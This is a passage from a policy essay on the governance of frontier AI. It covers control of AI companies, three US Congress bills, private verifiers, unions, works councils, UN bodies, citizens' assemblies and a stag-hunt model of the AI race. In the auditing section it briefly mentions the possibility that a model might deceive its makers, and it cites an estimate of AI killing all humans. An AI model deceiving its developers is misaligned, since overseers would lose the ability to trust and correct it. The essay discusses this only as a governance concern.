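Anthropic sold more than a billion shares without giving up control, a warning that spreading ownership may not spread control. Ordinary voting shares would give the public more say, although most small investors leave their votes to fund managers. The researcher Beren Millidge goes further in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that people who own capital but leave AI to manage it may lose their influence, much as landed aristocrats lost theirs to industrialists. The comparison is suggestive, but industrialists owned their factories, while an AI system has no legal right to own anything unless people grant it one.

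Public ownership can mean a fund that collects dividends or a state that gives orders. A government that wants only to block certain decisions doesn't need to own much. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the US government took a single "golden share", which lets the president veto some decisions, such as moving production abroad. It works rather like the founders' share at Anthropic. An elected government would be easier to remove than the founders, but it already controls the police and would be strongly tempted to use the company against its opponents.

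Licensing lets a public body set conditions that a company must meet before releasing a model. The company stays privately owned, so the state can block a release without running the business. The drawback is that large companies can afford the paperwork and small ones may not, which could leave the state regulating a market with fewer alternatives.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, are the only remedy that would have kept working after the June order, because nobody can switch off copies that customers already have. Even a weaker open model can be a useful reserve. Suppose the hypothetical country's employers have cut their staff to 83,300 and keep an open model in reserve that raises output by 10% instead of 20%. If a foreign government blocks the better model, output falls to $5.5 billion instead of $5 billion, so the reserve halves the loss. Users still need computing power,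 which data centre owners can refuse to sell them.

A legal right of access would make AI companies more like telephone companies, which in many countries must serve any customer who pays. It would stop an AI company from threatening to cut off an employer or political party it disliked. A foreign government could still have access cut off, because an American company, for example, has to obey the American government's orders whatever it has promised its customers. A country could reduce that danger by requiring important services to use two suppliers from different countries.

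### Misuse, and leaders who mean well

The main objection to spreading control is that it puts dangerous abilities in more hands. Suppose that each holder of a system that could help make a biological weapon has a 0.1% chance of misusing it in a given year. The chance that at least one holder does so that year is about 1% with ten holders and 63% with 1,000. Safeguards reduce these chances for models that a company runs on its own servers, but people who download a model can remove its safeguards.

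This objection is very strong against open release of the most dangerous systems, but weak against giving more people the power to veto their use. If using such a system requires the agreement of two independent people, and each would go along with misuse one time in a thousand, both will agree only one time in a million. Armed forces use this principle to guard nuclear weapons. So a country can limit who may use a dangerous model and still increase the number of bodies that can stop its use. Vetoes cause delay, however, and a body that has one can hold up good uses to extract favours. For a customer-service model, which offers little help to a weapon maker, wider access is better on balance.

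The opposite reply is that good people already have control. Anthropic's filing describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their pledges count in their favour, and so does the fact that seven people share control. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg alone controls most of the votes, whereas Anthropic's founders need a majority among themselves. If they cannot reach one, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares.

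But the founders will face suppliers they owe billions and governments that can shut down their products, and good intentions will not help them decide when to give way. Some founders may also leave. If four do, the special share stays in effect, and any two of the remaining three can direct 50.1% of the vote.

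## Legislatures, regulators, unions and international bodies as deciders

Anthropic's founders can outvote the company's public shareholders, but the company must still obey laws passed by a legislature. A legislature can bind every company that does business in its country and can delegate part of that power to a regulator. Unions and employers can bind each other by contract. International bodies can rarely bind anyone who has not agreed to be bound. The hypothetical country could give each of these bodies part of the decision about the customer-service model, but each would listen to different people.

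### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

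Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, sponsors the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft.

| Bill | What Congress would decide | What it would leave to the regulator | Who would test the models |
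|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Large developers must accept outside assessment, but no binding safety standards apply | Which assessors to license, when to block a model | Private organisations |
| MONITOR Act | No advanced model may come out without approval | Whether to approve each model | Private organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Models must meet government standards, and developers are liable for unintended actions against third parties | The standards themselves, and limits on how fast capabilities may grow | Government staff inside the companies |

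These bills leave some large value judgements to whoever applies them. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats a model's safeguards as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is the break-even calculation, but the definition does not specify whose benefits count. For the customer-service model, that choice moved the break-even from 6% a year to 3%, so two licensed assessors who both estimated a 5% chance of failure could lawfully reach opposite verdicts. Congress could make that choice itself by adding a sentence to the definition.

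The SAFE AI draft leaves even more to officials. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues think this power would effectively let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They rate the draft the strongest of the three, partly because only it addresses pace. But the right pace is largely a value judgement, and the draft would leave it to testers unless Congress wrote an initial limit into the act.

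None of the three regulators would be an independent agency, since the president can dismiss the commerce secretary. Under the July FRONTIER text, the secretary also appoints the official who writes the rules. Voters would therefore keep some control through presidential elections, but a president could press the regulator to spare a friendly company or punish a hostile one.

The July version does put some limits on that. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order against a model would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding of danger. Each order would have to state its basis, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify it. The June order that shut off Anthropic's models came with no specific reasons. Under this bill, officials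 would have had to give specific reasons to issue it on grounds of imminent catastrophe, though they might have argued that export controls were a separate matter.

#### Wages and ownership

Hashim and colleagues mention no rule on wages or ownership in their comparison of the three bills. The FRONTIER Act came from a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists AI education and the workforce among the draft's subjects, but the July bill kept only the part on frontier oversight. The SAFE AI draft's liability rule would not help a dismissed call-centre worker either, because it covers a model's unintended actions, and an employer who replaces staff with a model is using it as intended.

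Other bills address these questions separately. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill on ownership would take half the stock of the largest AI companies. A Democratic and a Republican senator introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in 2025. It would require companies to tell callers when they are talking to an AI and to transfer them to a person in the United States on request. Separate bills are easier to draft and pass, but Congress could approve the safety rules and never act on the rest.

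Sanders has also proposed that Congress itself make the largest decision, whether to allow superintelligence. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that his September bill would ban it permanently and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry. The bill would leave officials much less discretion over the goal. But a permanent ban would also bind people who later had better safety methods, unless Congress voted to repeal it.

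### Gridlock, polarisation and election money

A legislature represents more people than any other body in the country, but it is slow. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its two-year term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would not apply for another 18 months.

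Schiff wants Congress to act, but he admits in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that Congress failed to regulate social media and is still failing to do so, and that he is "far from an expert" on AI.

Congress can move faster when it wants to, at least in introducing a bill, which is easier than passing one. Many observers thought the June draft was unlikely to get out of committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026), but its core became a bill within seven weeks. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls that fast for Congress on any subject.

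Polarisation seems to be less of an obstacle on AI than on most subjects. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal jointly pressing their leaders for a vote on their AI bill. But agreeing that AI is dangerous is easier than agreeing on who should pay for its effects, and the SAFE AI draft has only one Republican sponsor.

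Election spending is a more serious problem. Leading the Future, a political fund whose main backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, announced in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The first two sums together are more than nine times Anthropic's gift. AI companies and their investors supplied much of the money on both sides, and customer-service workers have no fund of comparable size.

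These sums are small compared with the billions that Americans spend on a national election, but they can matter a great deal in a single district. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law who was running for Congress. Even if such a campaign fails, other legislators may notice that sponsoring a strict bill can make them targets too. Hashim and colleagues expect spending in the 2028 election to far exceed that of 2026.

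Companies also influence legislation by drafting bills. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. In response to the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

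All this is a good reason to leave the technical details to experts, since legislators would write them badly and update them late, but a poor reason to let experts choose the goals. While Congress is deadlocked, the companies go on deciding, so the deadlock most benefits the people who fund campaigns. Campaign money can also influence a regulator, because the politicians who receive it choose the regulator, set its budget and can narrow its powers. In a letter to the Senate published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of campaign groups asks for a division of labour consistent with this view, in which the government rather than the companies would set binding standards and independent evaluators would test the models.

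A legislature can also reduce the harm from its slowness by passing a short law that expires after two or three years and lets a regulator update the tests.

### Elected and appointed regulators

How a country chooses its regulators can change who benefits from their decisions, even if the candidates are equally expert. The best-known evidence comes from electricity regulation in the United States. In most states the governor appoints the commissioners who set electricity prices, while in about ten states voters elect them. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate compared the two systems in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003).

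Their explanation is that voters have one vote for governor to cover every issue. Suppose a state has 1,000 voters, and 100 of them own shares in the electricity company or work for it. The other 900 would like cheaper electricity, but they vote on taxes and split evenly, 450 to 450. The 100 with a stake in the company vote on electricity prices. A candidate who promises to appoint a regulator friendly to the company wins those 100 without losing anyone else, so both candidates make the promise. If voters elect the regulator separately, electricity prices are the main issue, and the candidate who favours consumers wins 900 to 100.

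Besley and Coate tested this with price data from many states over several decades, allowing for differences such as income. Households paid less for electricity in states that elected their regulators. But states seldom change their system, so the lower prices may reflect other differences between states that the data do not capture. Low prices also aren't always good for consumers in the long run. John Formby and colleagues found in 1995 that electricity companies had lower credit ratings in states with elected regulators, which makes it more expensive for them to borrow for new power stations and lines.

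An elected AI commissioner might similarly do more for callers than an appointed one, but not necessarily for the people who answer the calls. Customer-service workers are only 0.5% of the hypothetical country's adults, and the rest might vote for cheaper service. Electing the regulator protects a large group with a small interest in the outcome, but not a small group whose livelihood is at stake. A seat on the regulator's board or a separate right to bargain would be more useful to the workers.

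### Licensing private bodies to certify developers

Governments find it hard to hire people who can test frontier models, so the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely on private organisations for testing. The July version of the FRONTIER Act calls them independent verification organisations, or IVOs. To get a licence, an IVO would have to submit a plan for assessing developers, and the regulator would have to find it independent of the AI industry. Every developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain an IVO. If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who alone could stop the model.

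Andrew Freedman argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he calls for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who answer for real-world results. Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes this idea. Competing verifiers could try different tests, and the regulator could drop methods that worked badly.

The main objection is that companies choose and pay their own assessors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues changed the rules for a random group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings.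 These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution.

An AI law could easily copy the Gujarat reforms, though the July bill adopts only part of them. The bill requires IVOs to disclose their funding and calls for a yearly report to Congress on their independence, but the developer still picks the IVO. Pollution readings are also much easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a model might deceive its makers.

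The small number of developers makes competition among assessors more dangerous. If five companies of equal size each hire one assessor, an assessor that loses a client loses a fifth of the available business. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch. The institute also points out that government testing is only as good as CAISI's staff and tools, so choosing it means paying for them.

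To keep assessors careful, the July text requires the regulator to revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. This gives IVOs a reason to report problems, but it also gives cautious ones a reason to recommend every fix they can think of, which protects their licences without showing the developer which fixes matter most.

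The regulator might not be ready. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the July bill creates the responsible official in a single line of its definitions and gives that official 180 days to write the main rules. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* adds that an employee who saw a violation would have no route for reporting it. A government that licenses private assessors doesn't have to hire many testers, but it still needs enough to know when an assessor is wrong.

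### Unions and employers

Of these methods, only collective bargaining lets the workers who use an AI system negotiate directly over it. A union and an employer can agree on what the system may do, who must consent and how they will share the gains. A court or arbitrator can enforce the contract, and the parties need not wait for a general law. However, the contract binds only the people it covers, and the main way to break a deadlock is a strike or a lockout.

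#### Hollywood

In 2023, about 11,500 film and television writers went on strike for 148 days, and AI was one of the main disputes. Their contract with the studios lets a writer use AI if the company agrees, but the company cannot require it. The studios also agreed not to treat AI output as source material. Otherwise a studio could have generated a rough script, hired a writer to "adapt" it and paid the lower rate for a rewrite.

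Actors struck for 118 days in the same year and won rules on digital copies. A studio that wants to use a digital copy of an actor it has hired must get the actor's consent and, in many cases, pay for the days the actor would have worked. If copying an actor costs as much as employing one, the studio has little reason to do it just to save on wages. Video-game performers won similar rules on consent and disclosure in 2025, after a strike of nearly a year. They can also suspend their consent during a strike, so that a company cannot replace them with their digital copies.

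The contracts control how studios use AI better than they control how much work there is. The writers' union counted 1,319 fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the season before, a fall of 42%. The strike and the studios' decision to make fewer shows explain much of that fall, so it would be wrong to blame AI or the contract. Still, requiring a person to write each script doesn't replace the jobs lost when studios make fewer shows. The contract also left unsettled whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts, and preserved each side's legal position. Each film contract lasted about three years, so the writers could raise the issue again soon.

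#### Sharing the gains from machines

Unions have bargained over larger productivity gains than Hollywood's. In 1960, dockworkers on the American west coast agreed to let employers bring in machines and drop old work rules. In return, employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. Both sides gained, but the guarantees covered only fully registered dockworkers, not the newer, lower-status workers who did the same job.

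German data show the same division between people with jobs and people looking for them. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), by Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, followed workers from 1994 to 2014. Robots did not raise factory workers' risk of losing their jobs, and many workers moved to new tasks at the same employer. The loss of factory jobs came entirely from employers hiring fewer young people. In the regions with the most robots, productivity rose but the labour share fell, even though Germany has strong unions.

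The customer-service industry could easily follow this pattern. If customers want no more calls answered than before, employers need 16,700 fewer workers. If a quarter of the 100,000 workers leave voluntarily each year, employers could make this cut in about eight months without dismissing anyone. A union could therefore win a promise of no dismissals at little cost to employers, and its members would keep their jobs. The 16,700 people whom the call centres would otherwise have hired have no vote in the union and may never learn that they missed out on these jobs.

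Unions leave out many current workers too. Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to one. Freelancers often cannot bargain together, because competition law may treat them as separate businesses fixing prices. Callers take no part in the bargaining either, although they pay more if the union and the employer settle their differences by raising prices.

#### Works councils

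In Germany, employees at any workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council, whether or not they belong to a union. An employer needs the council's approval before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. A customer-service model that records calls and scores the person answering them would almost certainly need this approval. If the two sides cannot agree, a committee with a neutral chair makes a binding decision. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system can bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense.

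The council has less power over jobs. If an employer plans large staff cuts, the council can insist on compensation for the people who lose their jobs, but it cannot forbid the cuts. It may not call a strike, and unions rather than councils normally negotiate pay. Its rights over technology are also limited. In 2024, a Hamburg court ruled that an employer could allow ChatGPT without the council's consent because employees used it through their own accounts, where the employer could not see what they did.

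Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer reviewed research on works councils and worker directors in *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022) and found mostly zero or small positive effects on pay and company performance. A works council is therefore a sensible body to decide whether a model may score each call, but it is too weak to decide what happens to $1.2 billion.

### International bodies

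AI companies sell across borders, so a country may want rules that other countries share. The European Union can make law that binds companies directly in all its member states, as it did with the AI Act of 2024. No institution has comparable power worldwide. The UN Security Council can issue binding orders on threats to peace, but the United States and China, where most frontier AI companies are based, each have a veto.

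#### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on non-military AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals, not as government delegates. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel summarises evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects, but must not tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and other groups discuss policy. The General Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

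This design is meant to separate facts from values. A government can reject a proposal in the dialogue without disputing the science, and the panel can report bad news without negotiating over it. The separation cannot be complete, because the panel's members still choose which effects to study first. A panel that spent its first year on biological weapons and left wages for later would have set a priority, regardless of its findings.

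The panel was subject to politics despite its independence. When the General Assembly voted on its members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States has the most frontier AI companies, and since it opposed a panel that cannot even make recommendations, it is unlikely to accept a stronger body soon.

#### The talks between the United States and China

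The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, have preferred to talk directly to each other. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

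The talks therefore produced little that anyone could enforce. They set no limit on capability, arranged no inspections and left each government to decide what "human control" requires. The incident channel may be the most useful result, because a warning about a dangerous model helps both sides even if they otherwise distrust each other. Two leaders can also agree on such measures in a day, while an agreement among 193 countries may take years.

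#### Countries without a frontier company

Most countries had no part in those talks, although AI will affect their workers and security too. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory group found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven earlier international AI initiatives outside the UN, while seven countries belonged to all of them. The excluded countries can easily win votes in the General Assembly, where each country has one vote, but powerful countries can ignore its resolutions.

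The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, represents workers more directly. Each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate. Each delegate votes separately, so a worker delegate from the Philippines can vote differently from the Philippine government. The delegates can write a treaty on dismissals by AI, but it would bind only the countries that ratify it.

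Access to customers gives smaller countries more leverage than votes do. The seller of the customer-service model could earn at most about $1.2 billion a year in the hypothetical country. If the seller's worldwide revenue is $60 billion, that country alone could deny it at most about 2%, and the seller might leave rather than comply. Ten such countries with a common rule could put about 20% at risk, but they would first have to agree on the rule, and each would be tempted to abandon it in exchange for a data centre.

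### Dividing the customer-service decision

The hypothetical country could divide the decision among these bodies by the kind of power each has.

| Body | Its part of the decision | Whom it represents | Likely speed | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Whether to admit the model, how much risk to accept, how to tax the gain | All voters | Months or years | Deadlock, or campaign money |
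| Regulator | Whether the model meets the legal limit, and when to suspend it | The public, through its legal mandate | Days for a suspension, months for a rule | Dependence on the industry for staff and information |
| Unions and employers | How call centres use the model, and the split between pay and profit | Members and shareholders | Weeks, or months with a strike | A deal at the expense of callers and future workers |
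| International bodies | Shared evidence and warnings about failures | Governments | Hours for a warning, years for a treaty | A powerful country stays out |

Parliament has to act first, because the others need to know what limits they must work within. Suppose it allows the model on condition that the yearly probability of a serious failure stays below 3%. The unions and employers then agree to share the gain equally. Each of the 100,000 workers gets a raise of $6,000, to $42,000, and the labour share settles at about 58%.

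If the regulator later raises its estimate to 5% and suspends the model, the suspension should override the agreement, since two private parties cannot consent to a risk on everyone else's behalf. A three-month suspension would cost the industry $300 million in output, and employers would still have to pay $150 million in raises over those months with no gain to fund them. The unions and employers can avoid a second dispute by deciding in advance whether a suspension also pauses the raise. Parliament could raise the limit to 5% if it thought the model was worth the risk, but it should have to vote openly on the law rather than pressure the regulator to lower its estimate.

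A union might also refuse something that parliament allows, for example by accepting the model as an adviser to its members but not as a replacement for them. Its contract would be consistent with the law, which permits employers to use the model but does not require them to. But call centres without a union could automate fully, charge less and take business from the unionised ones. Parliament would then have to choose between letting the agreement collapse and extending its terms to the whole industry, as France routinely does with collective agreements. Extending them would protect current workers but make callers pay more, so parliament would again be deciding who gains and who loses.

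## Citizens' assemblies and public consultations

Parliament could ask the public before it decides whether to favour callers or call-centre staff. The usual objection is that most people know too little about AI for their answers to be of much use.

### Where the public and AI experts disagree

In 2024 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked more than 5,000 US adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions. The experts lived in the United States and had presented or published work at one of 21 AI conferences.

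| Answer | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 15% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| Government will probably regulate too little | 58% | 56% |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 55% | 57% |

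The headline *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) fits the first four rows, but in the last two the figures for experts and the public are almost identical. Majorities of both groups had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly. Among the experts, 60% of those at universities lacked that confidence, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Both kinds of expert understand the technology, so something other than knowledge probably explains the gap.

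Evidence will eventually show which group was closer on the number of jobs, but whether AI's effect is "positive" is partly a matter of values. A researcher and a call-centre worker could agree that the customer-service model will eliminate 16,700 jobs and still disagree about whether cheaper calls are worth the lost jobs. The experts may also be more optimistic because many of them expect to benefit.

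The public has since become more pessimistic about jobs. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* reports that 71% of the 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, while 5% expected more. The experts' figure dates from 2024, so it may have changed too.

*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites polls in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction until safeguards were in place. The last question combines AI development with data-centre construction, so someone who only objects to a nearby data centre might say yes. As Austin reports them, none of the questions mentions the cures that a pause might delay. *Citizens’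 Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) treats polls as only broad indicators of what people want.

### How an assembly works

A citizens' assembly gives a small group of people time and information that a poll does not. Organisers usually choose members through two lotteries. In the first, they invite thousands of people at random, and typically only a few per cent accept. Those volunteers tend to be older and better educated than the general population, so a second lottery selects a group of them that matches the population in age, sex, region and education. The second lottery can't correct for traits nobody measured, such as an unusual willingness to give up several weekends, though paying members and providing childcare helps.

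Next, a panel of advisers who disagree with each other chooses the witnesses. Members question the witnesses, then discuss the evidence in small groups, where trained facilitators keep the most confident speakers from taking over. Finally, the members draft recommendations, vote on them and send them to whoever commissioned the assembly.

The best evidence that deliberation changes minds comes from subjects other than AI. In September 2019, Stanford researchers brought about 500 American voters to Texas for a long weekend of discussion. Support among Democrats for giving every newborn child a government-funded bond fell from 62% to 21%. The policy closely resembles the capital accounts that Anthropic wants to extend, so the support those accounts receive in polls may also fall once people discuss them. Republicans moved about as far on immigration, where their support for making undocumented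 immigrants leave before they could apply to return fell from 79% to 40%. People can evidently revise their views after a few days of learning about a policy's consequences, although this does not prove that their later views are wiser.

An assembly still needs a suitable question. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, an essay from 2026, proposes that assemblies set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency and review afterwards whether officials acted legitimately, but leave the diagnosis of technical incidents to others.

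For the customer-service model, an assembly could choose how much weight the break-even calculation gives to gains that go abroad and to losses in a disaster. Members would not need to understand the model, because the organisers could show them how each choice changes the acceptable yearly chance of serious failure, for example from 6% to 2%.

### What deliberations on AI have changed

Belgium held a national panel on AI while it chaired the Council of the European Union in 2024. Sixty residents, chosen by lot, met over three weekends and gave the government their views on how Europe should handle the technology. But negotiators had already agreed on the EU's AI Act in December 2023, so the panel came too late to influence Europe's main AI law.

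Meta has run the largest exercises, working with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries took part in a 2022 forum on harassment in virtual reality. Support for letting the platform's owner see video from members-only spaces rose during the discussions to about 70%. Two forums on generative AI followed in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people.

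In the 2023 forum, majorities in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States accepted chatbots that use a person's past conversations to improve their answers, as long as people know about it. Two years later Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the advertisements they see. Meta informed users, but the forum majorities had accepted the use of conversations to improve answers, which is a different purpose from targeting advertisements. When a company picks the question, it can easily get consent for a different use of data from the one it later adopts.

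In November 2025 Stanford ran a joint forum for several companies, including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal. About 500 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. They were fairly comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but wanted a person to approve risky ones. Designers can use these preferences, though the companies had made no binding promise to follow them.

Governments have made few such promises either. Canadian assemblies on online speech proposed a digital regulator and an ombudsperson, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. A 2024 government bill would have created similar offices, but it lapsed when parliament's session ended in January 2025.

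Most of the activity on AI in 2026 has been preparation. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to put public deliberation into international AI governance, published a white paper in July and was designing community assemblies by September. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) listed designs that would be cheaper than a single world assembly, such as a network of local discussions that follow a common plan and contribute to one global report.

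### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Soon after Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace of AI development, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed on September 23, 2026, that a global citizens' assembly set the pace. The assembly would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

Landemore and Tang see two linked races, one among companies and the other between the United States and China. American companies and officials argue that regulation would let China win, so the second race gives them an excuse for the first. Landemore and Tang think such races are closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people think of them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

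The name comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay in position, but each could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will go after one. In the AI version, the stag is enough time to make AI safe and the hare is a temporary lead.

With two countries, A and B, and illustrative payoffs, one number separates the two games.

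| What happens | A's payoff in a stag hunt | A's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 4 | 4 |
| A races, B slows down | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| A slows down, B races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A should race even if it is certain that B will slow down, because 5 is more than 4. In the stag hunt, A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *q*, slowing down is worth 4*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so slowing down is better when *q* is above two thirds. A would therefore slow down without being forced, but only if it had good reason to trust B.

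Trust becomes harder with more players. Suppose A faces four rivals instead of one, and a single defector would ruin the slowdown. To be two-thirds sure that all four will comply, A must be about 90% sure of each one.

#### Whether it really is a stag hunt

Which game governments are playing depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose a lead that ends safely is worth 5 to the leader and a lead that ends in disaster is worth −5. If the chance of disaster is 20%, racing alone is worth 3, as in the stag hunt. If there is no danger, it is worth 5, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The game changes when the chance of disaster is 10%. Two governments with identical values could therefore be playing different games if they disagree about how likely disaster is.

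Some people inside the companies put the danger that high. Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. American officials seem to see it differently. Austin reports that President Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down, and that an official at the Federal Trade Commission spoke of needing to win the race "absolutely". A government that holds this view would keep racing even with proof that China had stopped.

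Tang's own example supports this point. To show that countries can escape such a trap, Tang cites the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The protocol reassured its members, but it also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside. This made staying outside expensive, which corresponds to lowering the 5 in the table.

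#### Verification and the witness

If the race is a stag hunt, each side must know the other is keeping its promise. Landemore and Tang argue that this takes both verification and a witness every side believes. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could see whether a company was keeping to the agreed pace, but a rival has little reason to believe evaluators whom the company engaged and who apply its own risk thresholds.

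In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists likewise complains that safety claims still depend entirely on tests run by the companies or by assessors they chose. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a joint standards body, but Austin points out that no public regulator oversees it. On the difficulties of verification, Panda (2026) draws on the history of nuclear arms control in *Trust, but P(verify)* to argue that definitions are both tedious and critical, and that experts should prepare the technical work before a political opening appears.

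The argument that evaluators need a credible witness is persuasive, but it is less clear that ordinary citizens could be one. They could not inspect a training run, so they would have to decide which experts to believe. If a global assembly of 100 people matched the world's population, about 17 would come from China and four from the United States. The Chinese members might not be free to contradict their government, and the US government might well reject a body with so few Americans. International inspectors like those who check nuclear sites seem better placed to establish who is cheating. The assembly's strength would be in establishing how much risk people are willing to take.

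### Power or influence

An assembly's recommendations become policy only if somebody with legal power adopts them. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chairwoman considered the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. In 2017, 64% of the members who voted favoured allowing abortion for any reason. The government then called a referendum on removing the ban, and 66% of voters supported removal in May 2018.

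France's Citizens' Convention on Climate had a weaker result. President Macron promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", but then dropped or diluted many of them. In 2021 its members, who could do no more than judge the government's response, gave it an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

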